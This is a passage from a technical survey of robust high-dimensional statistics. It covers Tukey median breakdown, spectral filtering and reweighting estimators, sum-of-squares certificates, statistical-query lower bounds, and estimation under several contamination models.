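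The deepest point is accurate because it is at least as deep as the true mean, which has depth at least (1 − η)/2 in the contaminated data. Outliers make up at most η of all the data, so in every direction at least 1/2 − η/(1 − η) of the clean distribution lies on each side of the deepest point. At η = 1%, this is 49%, and a normal distribution has 49% of its probability beyond a point 0.025 from its centre. The deepest point is therefore within 0.025 of the true mean, whatever the number of coordinates.

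In a finite sample, the observed shares differ from the true ones. Because half-spaces have VC dimension d + 1, these differences are all at most of order √(d/n) simultaneously. They add the sampling term to the error, and the total matches the optimal rate. Chen and colleagues prove this for η below 1/5 and note that the proof works for η up to any constant below 1/3.

The guarantee disappears at η = 1/3, where η/(1 − η) reaches one half. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, retell an example in which the Tukey median breaks down at this level. Two-thirds of the data fill a ball evenly, and the adversary puts the other third at one distant point, which has depth 1/3. For any point in the ball, we can draw a hyperplane through it and the ball's centre, and the side without the outliers holds half the ball, or 1/3 of the data. No point is deeper than the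 outliers, so the estimate can land on them, however far away they are.

Zhu and colleagues show that the breakdown point falls to 1/4 in three or more dimensions if the adversary can also remove clean data, as in total variation contamination. In their example, the clean data are split equally among the four corners of a square. The adversary moves the data at one corner far out of the plane, which turns the square into a tall pyramid, and every point inside the pyramid has depth 1/4.

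These figures assume that the clean data are symmetric about their centre in every direction. Under this assumption, Liu, Luo and Zuo (2016) obtain the limit of 1/3 for finite samples in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*. *Tukey's Depth for Object Data* (2021) extends a breakdown point of at least 1/3 to a version of depth defined by distances between objects. Without symmetry, the guaranteed breakdown point is only 1/(d + 1), or about 0.01% for 10,000 coordinates.

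A different estimator, from Zhu and colleagues, restores the breakdown point of one half for symmetric data. It finds the permitted clean distribution whose half-space probabilities are closest to the observed shares of points in those half-spaces, and returns that distribution's centre. Like the Tukey median, it needs a number of points proportional to d.

### Why the search is impractical

Finding the deepest point exactly is NP-hard in general. The depth of even one candidate depends on infinitely many directions, and a bad estimate may look reasonable in nearly all of them. Diakonikolas and Kane write that known shortcuts for approximating the Tukey median become less accurate as the dimension grows.

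They also describe a more direct method with the same order of error. The learner takes the median of the data along each of a large set of directions, then uses linear programming to find a point that agrees with all these medians. The number of directions must be exponential in d to leave no gaps between them. If it were 2^d, the learner would need about a thousand directions for d = 10 and 10³⁰ for d = 100. Replacing the medians with trimmed means extends the method to sub-Gaussian data and data with bounded variance, but it still needs exponentially many directions.

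Chen and colleagues wrote software that uses a related depth to estimate covariance, and they consider it usable up to about ten dimensions. The next section covers polynomial-time estimators, which avoid the exhaustive search by looking for directions in which the data vary too much.

### Corruption rates near one half

Most of these guarantees assume that η stays a fixed distance below one half. For a single normal coordinate, the worst-case bias of the median rises slowly at first, then without limit as η approaches one half. It is 0.43 standard deviations at η = 25%, 0.97 at 40%, 2.06 at 49% and 2.88 at 49.9%.

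The growth is slow because normal tails are thin. When η is close to one half, outliers on one side can push the median to the point beyond which only about a fraction 1 − 2η of the clean data lie. For a normal distribution, that point is about √(2 log(1/(1 − 2η))) from the centre. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) proves that no estimator improves on this rate by more than a constant factor under Huber contamination. The paper also studies outliers restricted to shifted normal readings, where the error can shrink to zero, as a later section explains.

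In October 2026 Peng and Neykov settled the case of d coordinates for an adversary that sees the sample and replaces a fraction η of it. With variance 1, the smallest squared error that an estimator can guarantee is of order

d/(n(1 − 2η)) + η² log(e/(1 − 2η)).

The second term is the squared bias, which grows in the same way as under Huber contamination. In the first term, the effective sample size is n(1 − 2η) instead of n. An adversary with k corruptions can make the problem at least as hard as estimation from n − 2k clean points, because its k false points can offset the evidence from k genuine ones. At η = 49%, the effective sample size is only 2% of n, so with 10,000 coordinates, reducing the first term to 0.01 takes 50 million points instead of a million.

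Knowing more about the mean reduces only the first term. If at most s of the mean's coordinates are nonzero, d is replaced by s log(ed/s), which is about 79 for s = 10 and d = 10,000. The contamination term stays the same, because the adversary can hide a shift along a single coordinate.

### When the clean data do not fit the assumed family

The bias of order η depends on the distribution of the clean data. Waiting times, for example, often follow an exponential distribution, which is skewed. If its mean and standard deviation are both 1, its median is 0.69, so using the median to estimate the mean gives an error of 0.31 even without contamination. In normal data with the same standard deviation, it would take Huber contamination of about 19% to cause an error that large in the median. The trimmed mean does better on skewed data when the learner trims little, but it still underestimates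 the mean because trimming removes genuine long waits.

The guarantees for the median and the Tukey median also hold for some non-normal distributions. Chen and colleagues extend their depth guarantees to *elliptical* distributions, whose densities have elliptical contours. When the tails are so heavy that the mean does not exist, the learner estimates the centre of symmetry instead. The guarantees require symmetry and enough probability near the centre. The readings at −10, 0 and +10 were symmetric, but so few lay near the centre that 5% contamination moved the median to +10.

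Small departures from a normal distribution act like extra corruption. If the real distribution is within total variation τ of a normal one, an estimator that tolerates total variation contamination estimates the normal distribution's centre to within order η + τ. But the real distribution's mean may differ from this centre, because a few very large genuine values can raise the mean while barely moving the median. A hospital estimating its total costs needs the mean, even though the median better describes a typical patient.

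The assumption of a known variance is easier to relax. The Tukey median does not use the variance, and its error scales with the largest standard deviation in any direction. Peng and Neykov's estimator may use the variance, and they leave the case of unknown variance open. For normal data, the learner can estimate the variances and covariances from the contaminated sample. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, show that at corruption rates below 1/32, the unavoidable squared error from contamination, summed over all entries of the covariance matrix, is between order η² and order η² log²(1/η).

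## Estimating a mean efficiently in high dimensions

The estimators described so far either run quickly but have error that grows as η√d, or have error of order η but take exponential time. Two groups independently found polynomial-time estimators that avoid this trade-off almost entirely. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave estimators whose error under nasty noise does not depend on the number of coordinates d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, reduced the dependence on d to a factor of √log d, against a weaker adversary that controls each point with probability η.

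In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates and η = 1%, the coordinate-wise median was off by 1.27. Ignoring constants, the two new bounds are about 0.02 and 0.03.

### Outliers that matter raise the variance

In 10,000 dimensions, clean points typically lie about 100 from the mean. Outliers can lie at the same distance, so a learner cannot recognise every outlier, as with the planted points that mislead polynomial regression. If the adversary places 1% of the data 100 away in a single direction, the average moves by about 1. If it scatters the same outliers in random directions, the learner may be unable to tell them from clean points, but their effects on the average mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the learner only has to deal with outliers that pull the average in the same direction, and these increase the variance.

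Suppose the clean points follow a standard normal distribution along some direction, and outliers make up 10% of the data. To move the average by 1, the outliers must lie 10 away from the clean mean on average, since 10% × 10 = 1. The variance is then at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9.9, instead of 1. In general, if a fraction η of the data are outliers and they move the average by s, they lie about s/η away and add about s²/η to the variance.

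The learner does not know the direction in advance, but it can look for the one with the largest variance. The *covariance matrix* of a sample contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Its *top eigenvector* is the direction in which the points vary most, and its largest *eigenvalue* is the variance along that direction. Standard methods compute both quickly, but there is no comparably fast way to find the Tukey median's worst direction.

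### Stable samples

For the variance to be a reliable signal, the clean data must behave well even after the adversary has deleted some of them. Suppose the clean distribution has variance 1 in every direction, which a learner that knows the covariance can arrange by rescaling. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set of clean points (η, r)-*stable* if two conditions hold for every direction and every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of the points:

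- Along that direction, the subset's average is within r of the true mean.
- Along that direction, the subset's average squared distance from the true mean is within r²/η of 1.

For normal data at η = 1%, deleting the top 1% along some direction lowers the average by 0.027. Deleting the 1% farthest from the mean along that direction, on both sides, lowers the average squared distance by 0.075. A very large normal sample is therefore stable with r of about 0.028.

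Stability gives a bound on the error that the learner can check. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of the contaminated sample is 1 + λ. Let g be the distance between the average of the remaining clean points and the average of the outliers. Along the line that joins these two averages, the variance of the sample is

(1 − η) × (variance of the clean points) + η × (variance of the outliers) + η(1 − η)g².

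This sum is at most 1 + λ. By stability, the clean points have variance at least about 1 − r²/η, and the variance of the outliers cannot be negative, so g is at most of order √(λ/η) + r/η. The mean of the whole sample is ηg from the mean of the clean points, which is within r of the true mean, so the error is at most of order r + √(ηλ).

With η = 1%, r = 0.028 and a largest eigenvalue of 1.1, this calculation limits g to about 4.4 and the error to about 0.07, regardless of the number of coordinates. Even if all the outliers remain in the sample, they cannot push the error above this bound.

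### The filter

If the largest eigenvalue is too high, the learner removes suspicious points and tries again. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a version of this *filter* that works for any stable sample:

1. Compute the average of the current points, their covariance matrix and its top eigenvector v.
2. If the variance along v is at most 1 + 8r²/η, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average along v. Keep the ηn highest scores and set the rest to zero.
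4. Remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. Return to step 1.

Each pass removes at least the point with the highest score, so the filter needs at most n passes.

For example, suppose that 900 clean points follow a standard normal distribution along v, while 50 outliers lie at 10 and another 50 at 2. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 5.7, which is above the threshold of about 4 for normal data at η = 10%. The outliers at 10 have scores of 88. The other 50 points that keep their scores are all clean, with scores of about 7 on average. The first pass therefore removes all the outliers at 10 and about four clean points. The variance falls to about 1.1, so the filter stops and returns an average of about 0.1. The outliers at 2 remain, but they are too close to the clean points to shift the average much.

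### Why the clean points survive

The filter works because the outliers account for most of the total score. Suppose the variance along v is 1 + λ, with λ above 8r²/η. The scores add up to n(1 + λ) before step 3 sets any of them to zero. By stability, the clean points contribute little more than n(1 + r²/η), so the outliers contribute at least about two-thirds of nλ, which is more than 5nr²/η. There are at most ηn outliers, so the ηn highest scores add up to at least as much as the outliers' scores.

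Stability also limits how much of this total can come from clean points. The average squared distance is within r²/η of 1 both for all the clean points and for those left after excluding the high scorers. The high-scoring clean points therefore contribute at most about 2nr²/η, which is less than half the total. Since the chance of removal is proportional to the score, each pass removes on average at least as many outliers as clean points.

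The analysis of the whole run tracks the number of missing clean points plus the number of remaining outliers. With 10,000 points and η = 1%, this count starts at 200, because the adversary has replaced 100 clean points with 100 outliers. The count is never negative and no pass increases it on average, so the probability that it ever exceeds 600 is at most one third. If it never does, at least 94% of the clean points remain throughout, and the final error is of order r provided the original sample is stable for deletions of up to 6η.

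The learner can avoid the randomness by reducing each point's weight in proportion to its score instead of removing points. The clean points then never lose more total weight than the outliers do, but the procedure may take about ηn passes. Diakonikolas and Kane report that the random version usually needs only a few passes on real datasets.

The use of the top eigenvector is credited to *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, whose filter removed only outliers. This restriction lets some harmful outliers survive and leaves an error that grows with the logarithm of the dimension. The newer filters avoid this because they may also remove some clean points. The iterative polynomial filter for classifiers does the same, but uses polynomials instead of directions.

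### Accuracy, sample size and running time

The table gives the guarantees without constants or logarithmic factors in the sample size. The figures in brackets are for η = 1% and d = 1,000.

| Clean data | Error | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | η√log(1/η) (0.02) | d/η² (10 million) |
| Bounded average fourth power, variance 1 in every direction | η^(3/4) (0.03) | d/η^(3/2) (1 million) |
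| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √η (0.1) | d/η (100,000) |

In each row, the sample is just large enough to bring the ordinary sampling error, √(d/n), down to about the size of the error from contamination. Up to constants, these errors are the lowest achievable even with unlimited computing time, except that for normal data the filter's error exceeds the limit, which is of order η, by a factor of √log(1/η), or about 2 at η = 1%.

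Computing a top eigenvector requires multiplying by the data repeatedly, and each multiplication takes about nd steps. Earlier robust methods took at least order nd² steps in total when η was a fixed constant. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, reduced this to nd divided by a power of η, up to logarithmic factors. Their method holds its current guess at the mean fixed while it searches for good weights, which makes the search a convex problem whose structure allows a fast solution. A later method by Dong, Hopkins and Li removes the power of η and is still the fastest, according to Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*. With 100,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, nd is 100 million, while nd² is 100 billion.

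### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues use the covariance matrix differently. They point out that the top eigenvector alone can be misleading. An adversary can place a few outliers far from the mean on both sides along one direction, which raises the variance there without moving the average. The adversary can then use the remaining outliers to shift the average along another direction.

Their algorithm first discards or downweights very distant points. For normal data with equal variance in every direction, the outliers can then add at most order ηd in total to the variances of the d coordinates. The excess is therefore at most of order η per direction in the half of the directions with the smallest variance, so the sample average is accurate there by the bound r + √(ηλ). The algorithm keeps that part of the average, projects the data onto the other half of the directions and repeats.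 When one direction remains, it takes the median.

With 10,000 coordinates, this takes about 14 rounds. Each round adds an error of order η in a new set of directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The squares of these errors add up, which produces the factor √log d.

### Convex reweighting

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a method that searches over the weights of all the data points at once. The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − η)n), so the learner can discard at most a fraction η of the data. The learner looks for weights that give the weighted data a small variance in every direction. Such weights exist because equal weights on the remaining clean points have this property, but the learner does not know which points are clean.

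The set of permitted weights is convex, which usually makes a search easy. But the variance is measured from the weighted average, which moves when the weights change, so the problem as a whole is not convex.

The solution is to hold the centre fixed. In the example with 10% of the data at distance 10, weighting all points equally gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 9.9. If we keep the centre at 1 and move all the weight to the clean points, the average squared distance from the centre falls to 2. This average is linear in the weights when the centre is fixed, so the learner can rule out every weighting for which it is 9.9 or more and still keep the one that uses only clean points.

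The *ellipsoid method*, a general algorithm for convex problems, repeats such cuts until it reaches acceptable weights. The resulting estimator needs only a stable sample and runs in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice.

### The optimisation landscape

A simpler approach is to start with equal weights and repeatedly adjust them to lower the largest eigenvalue. Because the problem is not convex, the descent might stop at a poor solution. Oliveira and colleagues recount that Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi proved that the weights give an accurate estimate wherever the descent stops. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt then simplified the analysis for corruption rates below 1/3 and showed that at higher rates the descent can stop at very bad weights.

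In November 2026, Oliveira and colleagues explained this threshold using a hidden convex problem. If the learner knew the true mean and measured squared distances from it along each direction, the largest weighted average of these distances over all directions would be a convex function of the weights. Because the learner doesn't know the true mean, it measures from the weighted average of the data instead, so its adjustments are only approximately correct.

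Let κ be the fraction of the weight that the learner may remove, which is slightly more than η. Suppose the current weighted average is a distance s from the average under the best weights, and s is well above the unavoidable error. The hidden objective then exceeds its minimum by at least about s²(1 − κ)/κ, for much the same reason that outliers raise the variance. The error from using the wrong centre is at most about 2s². At κ = 10%, the excess is at least about 9s², which is larger than this error, so the learner makes progress. At κ = 1/3, both bounds equal 2s² and progress is no longer guaranteed. Oliveira and colleagues observed the same threshold in numerical experiments.

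Several standard descent methods provably work below the threshold. At each step, most of them do little more than compute one top eigenvector. One method multiplies each point's weight by a factor that falls as the point's score rises, then rescales the weights subject to the cap. A clean point that has lost weight can regain it, unlike in the filter. Very distant outliers slow these methods down, so it helps to discard those points first.

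The learner does not need to know how heavy the tails of the clean data are. If the covariance is known, or the variance is the same in every direction, the error matches the best rate for whichever moments are bounded. The sampling error depends on the total variance rather than on the dimension d. If one of 10,000 coordinates has variance 1 and the others have variance 0.0001, the total is about 2, so the sampling error is about √(2/n) instead of √(10,000/n).

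### Higher moments and sums of squares

The filter is less accurate when the covariance is unknown. Suppose η = 1% and the learner finds a variance of 2 along some direction. The clean data may have that variance, or they may have a variance of 1, with outliers at distance 10 from their mean adding the rest. In the second case, the outliers would shift the average by 0.1, or √η.

Fourth powers can distinguish these cases. The outliers would add 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, whereas that average is 12 for a normal distribution with variance 2. A bound on the average m-th power limits the shift to the order η^(1−1/m) given in the previous section.

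Finding the direction with the largest average fourth power is difficult because no eigenvector gives the answer. Storozhenko (2026), in *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions*, notes that even a rough approximation is hard for general distributions under the small-set expansion hypothesis, a standard conjecture about finding poorly connected groups in networks.

*Sum-of-squares* methods avoid the search by requiring a simple proof that no direction has a large average. For example, suppose two independent coordinates each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. Along the direction (a, b), where a² + b² = 1, the average fourth power is a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴. Since

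3(a² + b²)² − (a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴) = 2a⁴ + 2b⁴

is a sum of squares, it cannot be negative, so no direction has an average fourth power above 3. A computer can search for such a *certificate* by solving a convex problem whose size is d raised to a power of order m.

*Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (Kothari and Steurer, 2017) turned this idea into an estimator. The learner looks for a candidate clean sample that agrees with the data on all but ηn points and has a certificate. The candidate and the true clean sample then share at least a fraction 1 − 2η of their points. The certificates limit how much the other points can contribute in any direction, so the two sample means differ by at most order η^(1−1/m).

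Finding a candidate could take exponential time. The algorithm instead solves a relaxed problem, whose solution behaves like a probability distribution over candidates in every calculation with low-degree polynomials. The proof that the averages are close uses only such calculations, so it also applies to the relaxed solution. The algorithm returns the candidates' average mean under this solution.

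The method requires the clean data to have certificates, and for years researchers could prove this only for special families of distributions. Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) that every sub-Gaussian distribution has them. In October 2026 Storozhenko extended this to every log-concave distribution, including the exponential distribution, whose tails are heavier than sub-Gaussian tails. The proof splits a log-concave distribution into random pieces that are each sub-Gaussian, applies the 2024 certificates to the pieces and controls how the pieces vary. Earlier certificates for powers above the fourth became weaker as the dimension grew.

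For log-concave data with unknown covariance, the resulting error is of order mη^(1−1/m), measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction. A polynomial-time learner can therefore reach an error of η^0.99 for small enough η by choosing a large fixed m. However, the guarantee requires (md/η)^(Cm) points for some constant C, and this number grows very quickly with m. Even if C were 1, it would be more than 10¹⁸ for m = 4, d = 100 and η = 1%.

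Most of these guarantees require η to be below a small constant. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) removes this restriction for distributions with certificates, giving the first efficient algorithm with the best possible error, up to constants, over the whole range of corruption rates.

### Estimating the covariance

A learner can estimate a covariance matrix by treating it as a mean. If the clean points have mean zero, each entry of the matrix is the average product of two coordinates, so the learner can replace each point with the d² products of its coordinates and estimate their mean. Otherwise, the learner first takes differences between pairs of points, which at most doubles the corruption rate.

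Running the filter also requires knowing how much the products vary, which depends on the covariance that the learner is trying to find. For normal data, Diakonikolas and Kane solve this in stages. Outliers can raise the sample covariance but can hardly lower it, so twice the sample covariance is a safe upper bound on the true one. This bound limits how much the products can vary, which lets the filter produce a better estimate and hence a tighter bound. Repeating this reduces the error to order √η, and further refinements that use the thin tails of the normal distribution reduce it to order η log(1/η).

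The error here is relative. It is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the entries, after rescaling space so that the true variance is 1 in every direction. The method needs about d²/η² points, or 4 million for d = 100 and η = 5%. Once the covariance is known, the learner can rescale the data and estimate the mean to within order η√log(1/η). An efficient learner can therefore avoid an error of √η on normal data with unknown covariance, provided it can collect on the order of d² points instead of d.

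Ozminkowski and colleagues describe a procedure by Novikov that achieves the same relative error for elliptical distributions, if the variance is spread over enough directions and η is not too small.

### An early practical test

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) ran what they believed to be the first experiments comparing these methods. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the filter behaves in practice. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers because its cut-offs were too cautious, so the 2017 version adjusted the cut-off until the filter removed roughly a fraction η of the data.

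In the main test, 90% of the points came from a normal distribution and 10% from a different one. The number of coordinates ranged from 100 to 400, with 1,000 points per coordinate. The errors of the plain average, the geometric median and two other standard methods grew with the dimension. The method of Lai and colleagues did much better, and the filter had the smallest error, almost equal to the error from averaging only the clean points. However, the outliers came from fixed distributions, whereas a nasty adversary could adapt them to the filter.

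The same study added false points to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation reproduce a rough map of Europe. The filter removed most of the false points and largely restored the map, but it also removed some real points, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, too few for the filter to distinguish from outliers.

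## Where efficient estimation falls short of the statistical limit

On normal data under nasty noise, the filter has error of order η√log(1/η), while the Tukey median has error of order η but takes exponential time. This is an *information–computation gap*, in which a learner with unlimited time can be more accurate than, on present evidence, any polynomial-time learner can. The gap is small here, since the factor √log(1/η) is below 4 even when η is one in a million. Other estimation problems have much larger gaps.

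### Why deleting clean points helps the adversary

This gap disappears under Huber contamination. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) cites a polynomial-time estimator with error of order η in that model, for normal data with variance 1 in every direction.

Suppose the contaminated data have variance at most 1 in every direction. The variance formula from the previous section then bounds how far Huber's adversary can move the average. This adversary cannot change the variance of the clean points, so they contribute 1 − η to the total. If the average outlier lies a distance g from the clean mean, the outliers add at least η(1 − η)g². The total stays within 1 only if g is at most 1/√(1 − η), so the outliers move the average by at most η/√(1 − η), or about 0.01 at η = 1%.

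A nasty adversary can first reduce the clean variance along one direction to 0.925 by deleting the 1% of clean points farthest from the mean in that direction. It can then put its outliers 2.9 away from the clean mean, which brings the variance back up to 1 and moves the average by 0.029. The learner could also check higher *moments*, which are averages of third, fourth and higher powers, but the adversary can disguise these too, up to an order that grows slowly as η shrinks.

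### Normal in every direction but one

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this into a lower bound for SQ algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. The learner has to determine whether the data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions or one that differs from it only along a hidden direction v, where the data follow another distribution A.

For small η, a nasty adversary can turn normal data with mean 100η into data from a distribution A whose first m moments equal those of a standard normal distribution, where m is of order log(1/η)^(1/4). The construction starts with the shifted normal distribution and adds a small polynomial to the middle of its density to correct the moments. A learner that estimates the mean with error below 50η could distinguish data from A from standard normal data, because the clean mean is 100η in the first case and 0 in the second.

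Averages of polynomials of degree up to m are identical in the two cases. Moments of order m + 1 can differ, but there are about d^(m+1) of them and the learner does not know which combination to examine. Guessing a direction u does not help much, because the effect of A along u shrinks like (u·v)^(m+1). In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.01, so for m = 4 the effect is of order 10⁻¹⁰.

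In d dimensions, there are exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. A query can detect only a few of them unless its tolerance is as small as d^(−cm) for some constant c. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a query so precise that answering it from data takes d^(Θ(m)) examples.

For error of order η, this makes the required computation at least d raised to a power of order log(1/η)^(1/4), which is more than polynomial in d and 1/η. Diakonikolas and colleagues also extend the filter to higher moments and reach error of order η with computation of d raised to a power of order √log(1/η). This is far less than the exponential search for the Tukey median requires.

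The same technique reveals gaps between the sample sizes needed with unlimited time and those needed by fast methods, even under Huber contamination. Suppose at most s of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero. With unlimited time, about s log d examples are enough for a fixed accuracy, while the known fast methods use about s² log d. For s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is about 920 examples versus 92,000, ignoring constants. Estimating the variance in every direction to within a constant factor takes about d examples with unlimited time and about d² with the known fast methods. In both problems, the SQ lower bounds nearly match the sample sizes that the fast methods use.

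### How strong the evidence is

A statistical query (SQ) lower bound relies on no unproved conjecture, but it does not cover algorithms that work with individual examples. Two such algorithms are Gaussian elimination, which learns parities from clean data, and LLL, a fast method for finding short vectors in a lattice. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) uses LLL to find hidden directions.

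Suppose the data take only integer values along a hidden direction v, with distribution A. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and their unknown integer values along v satisfy the same relation. The LLL algorithm recovers these integers from the relation, and solving a linear system then gives v. This works however many moments A shares with the normal distribution. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) proves that matching moments are enough to make the problem hard for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, even when A is discrete. Some problems that are hard for SQ algorithms therefore have fast solutions.

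Lattice-based methods are usually said to need almost perfect data. The version by Diakonikolas and Kane tolerates deviations from whole numbers only if they are exponentially small in the dimension d. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) notes that its own LLL method does not solve the hard cases in the statistical query (SQ) lower bounds because those cases are too spread out. The contaminated normal distribution is smooth, so it has no lattice structure for these methods to find.

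Researchers had generalised this reply into the *low-degree conjecture*. It predicts that if no low-degree polynomial of the data can tell two cases apart in a symmetric problem, no fast algorithm can either once the data contain some random noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version about somewhat slower algorithms, and Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the standard one. Mao constructs random networks in which every small set of possible links looks like fair coin tosses, although a hidden algebraic formula determines all the links. A fast test detects the formula even after coin tosses replace a small fixed share of the links. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives a more natural example, in which an unusual number of points lie close to a hidden subspace.

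A problem's tolerance of noise is therefore no longer enough to argue that an SQ-hard problem is hard for all efficient algorithms. But both counterexamples rely on special structure, and nobody has found anything similar in the contaminated normal distribution. The SQ bound still rules out the filter and most other known techniques. For some hidden-direction problems, Diakonikolas and Kane also cite hardness proofs that assume lattice problems or variants of *planted clique* are hard. Planted clique is the problem of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network.

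The hardness results below are also lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) algorithms or other restricted methods, so they do not rely on unproved conjectures. The barrier for half-spaces under Massart noise, by contrast, applies to all polynomial-time algorithms but depends on the assumption that Learning with Errors is hard.

### Outliers that are shifted copies of clean data

Under Huber contamination and nasty noise, some error remains however large the sample. If the adversary has less freedom, the error can shrink to zero, and the main question is how many examples it takes to reach error ε.

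In *mean-shift contamination*, each outlier is a clean point that the adversary has moved by an amount it chooses. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) analyses this model with the Fourier transform, which describes a distribution as a combination of waves. Every data point is a centre plus a random deviation, and the centre is the true mean with probability at least 1 − η. The learner knows the deviations' distribution, so it can divide out their effect. The result is within 2η of the pure wave that the true mean alone would produce.

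To rule out a candidate at distance ε from the true mean, the learner must compare the two at a frequency of order η/ε or higher, where their waves differ by more than the adversary can hide. Normal deviations almost erase high frequencies, so the learner needs about d·e^((η/ε)²) examples, ignoring constants in the exponent. At η = 10%, halving ε from 5% to 2.5% raises the exponential factor from about 55 to 9 million. Laplace deviations, whose density has a sharp peak, preserve high frequencies much better, so about dη²/ε⁴ examples are enough. Halving ε multiplies this number by only 16. Some distributions contain no frequencies above a certain level, and for these the error cannot shrink to zero.

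For normal data, an earlier polynomial-time estimator comes close to the best possible error. The general method of Diakonikolas and colleagues has to check exponentially many candidates. Faster algorithms exist for some other distributions, but they can need far more examples than necessary.

### Data that go missing selectively

In *realisable contamination*, the adversary can only hide data. For each possible value, it chooses a probability between 0 and η that a point with that value goes missing. In a medical study, for example, patients with severe symptoms might be more likely to drop out. The model resembles Massart noise, with missing points in place of flipped labels.

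The adversary can lower the density at any value to no less than 1 − η times its original level. If two normal distributions have means that differ by ε standard deviations, their densities differ by more than this factor only beyond about log(1/(1 − η))/ε standard deviations from the centre, so the learner has to rely on extreme values. At η = 20% and ε = 0.1, it needs values more than 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which make up about 1.3% of the clean data. At ε = 0.05, the threshold rises to 4.5 standard deviations, and only about four in a million clean values exceed it.

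With many coordinates, the learner would have to examine the tails in exponentially many directions. Fast methods instead use moments, and need them up to order about 1/ε². *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed η, about d·e^(1/ε²) examples are necessary and sufficient with unlimited time. The paper's polynomial-time method, based on sums of squares, needs about d^(1/ε²). For d = 100 and ε = 0.5, these formulas give about 5,500 and 100 million examples, ignoring constants.

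Verchand and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds for SQ algorithms, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares methods. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) shows a similar gap. The paper's algorithm also works when most of the data may be missing, but its running time grows extremely fast as ε shrinks.

The gap largely disappears in linear regression, where the learner estimates the coefficients that relate a response to d inputs. Verchand and colleagues nearly reach the statistical limit by minimising a simple convex loss, even when both the inputs and the response affect whether an example goes missing.

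### Regression with corrupted responses

In *oblivious contamination*, the adversary adds errors to the responses without regard to the inputs. If a share α = 1 − η of the responses is exactly right, the learner can recover the d coefficients exactly from about d/α examples, even if α is small. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the best known fast methods, which need about d/α². For d = 1,000 and α = 1%, the fast methods need about 10 million examples instead of 100,000.

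They prove that a fast SQ algorithm needs at least about √d/α² examples, and they conjecture that the true number is d/α². In the example, the proven bound is only about 316,000. The proof uses errors that are all multiples of a small step size. These errors are zero often enough to fit the model, yet their low-order moments are close to those of normal noise. Such data lie on a grid and contain no other noise, so lattice methods might work on them. This makes the bound weaker evidence of computational hardness than the one for the contaminated mean.

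A stronger adversary can replace a fraction η of the responses after seeing the inputs, but must decide each case separately. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the error can still shrink to zero for regression with one input. If corruption shifts the fitted response by about η at an input of size t, it changes the estimated slope by only about η/t, so the learner can reduce the error by keeping only the examples with large inputs.

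When the input has many coordinates, an example that is large in one direction may be small in another, so the best estimator has to search all directions. Contamination adds an error of order η/√log(nη²/d) to its estimate, provided nη² is well above d. At η = 10%, even a million examples per coordinate lower this error only from about 0.1 to 0.03, in units of the noise's standard deviation. Lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) algorithms and low-degree polynomials suggest that fast methods cannot improve on order η.

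### Confidence sets when the corruption rate is unknown

A *confidence set* is a region that contains the true mean with a stated probability, such as 95%. If η is known, a ball around a robust estimate with a radius of order √(d/n) + η is enough under Huber contamination. In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, settled how small the set can be when the learner knows only that η is at most 5%. The smallest possible diameter is of order

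1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/η).

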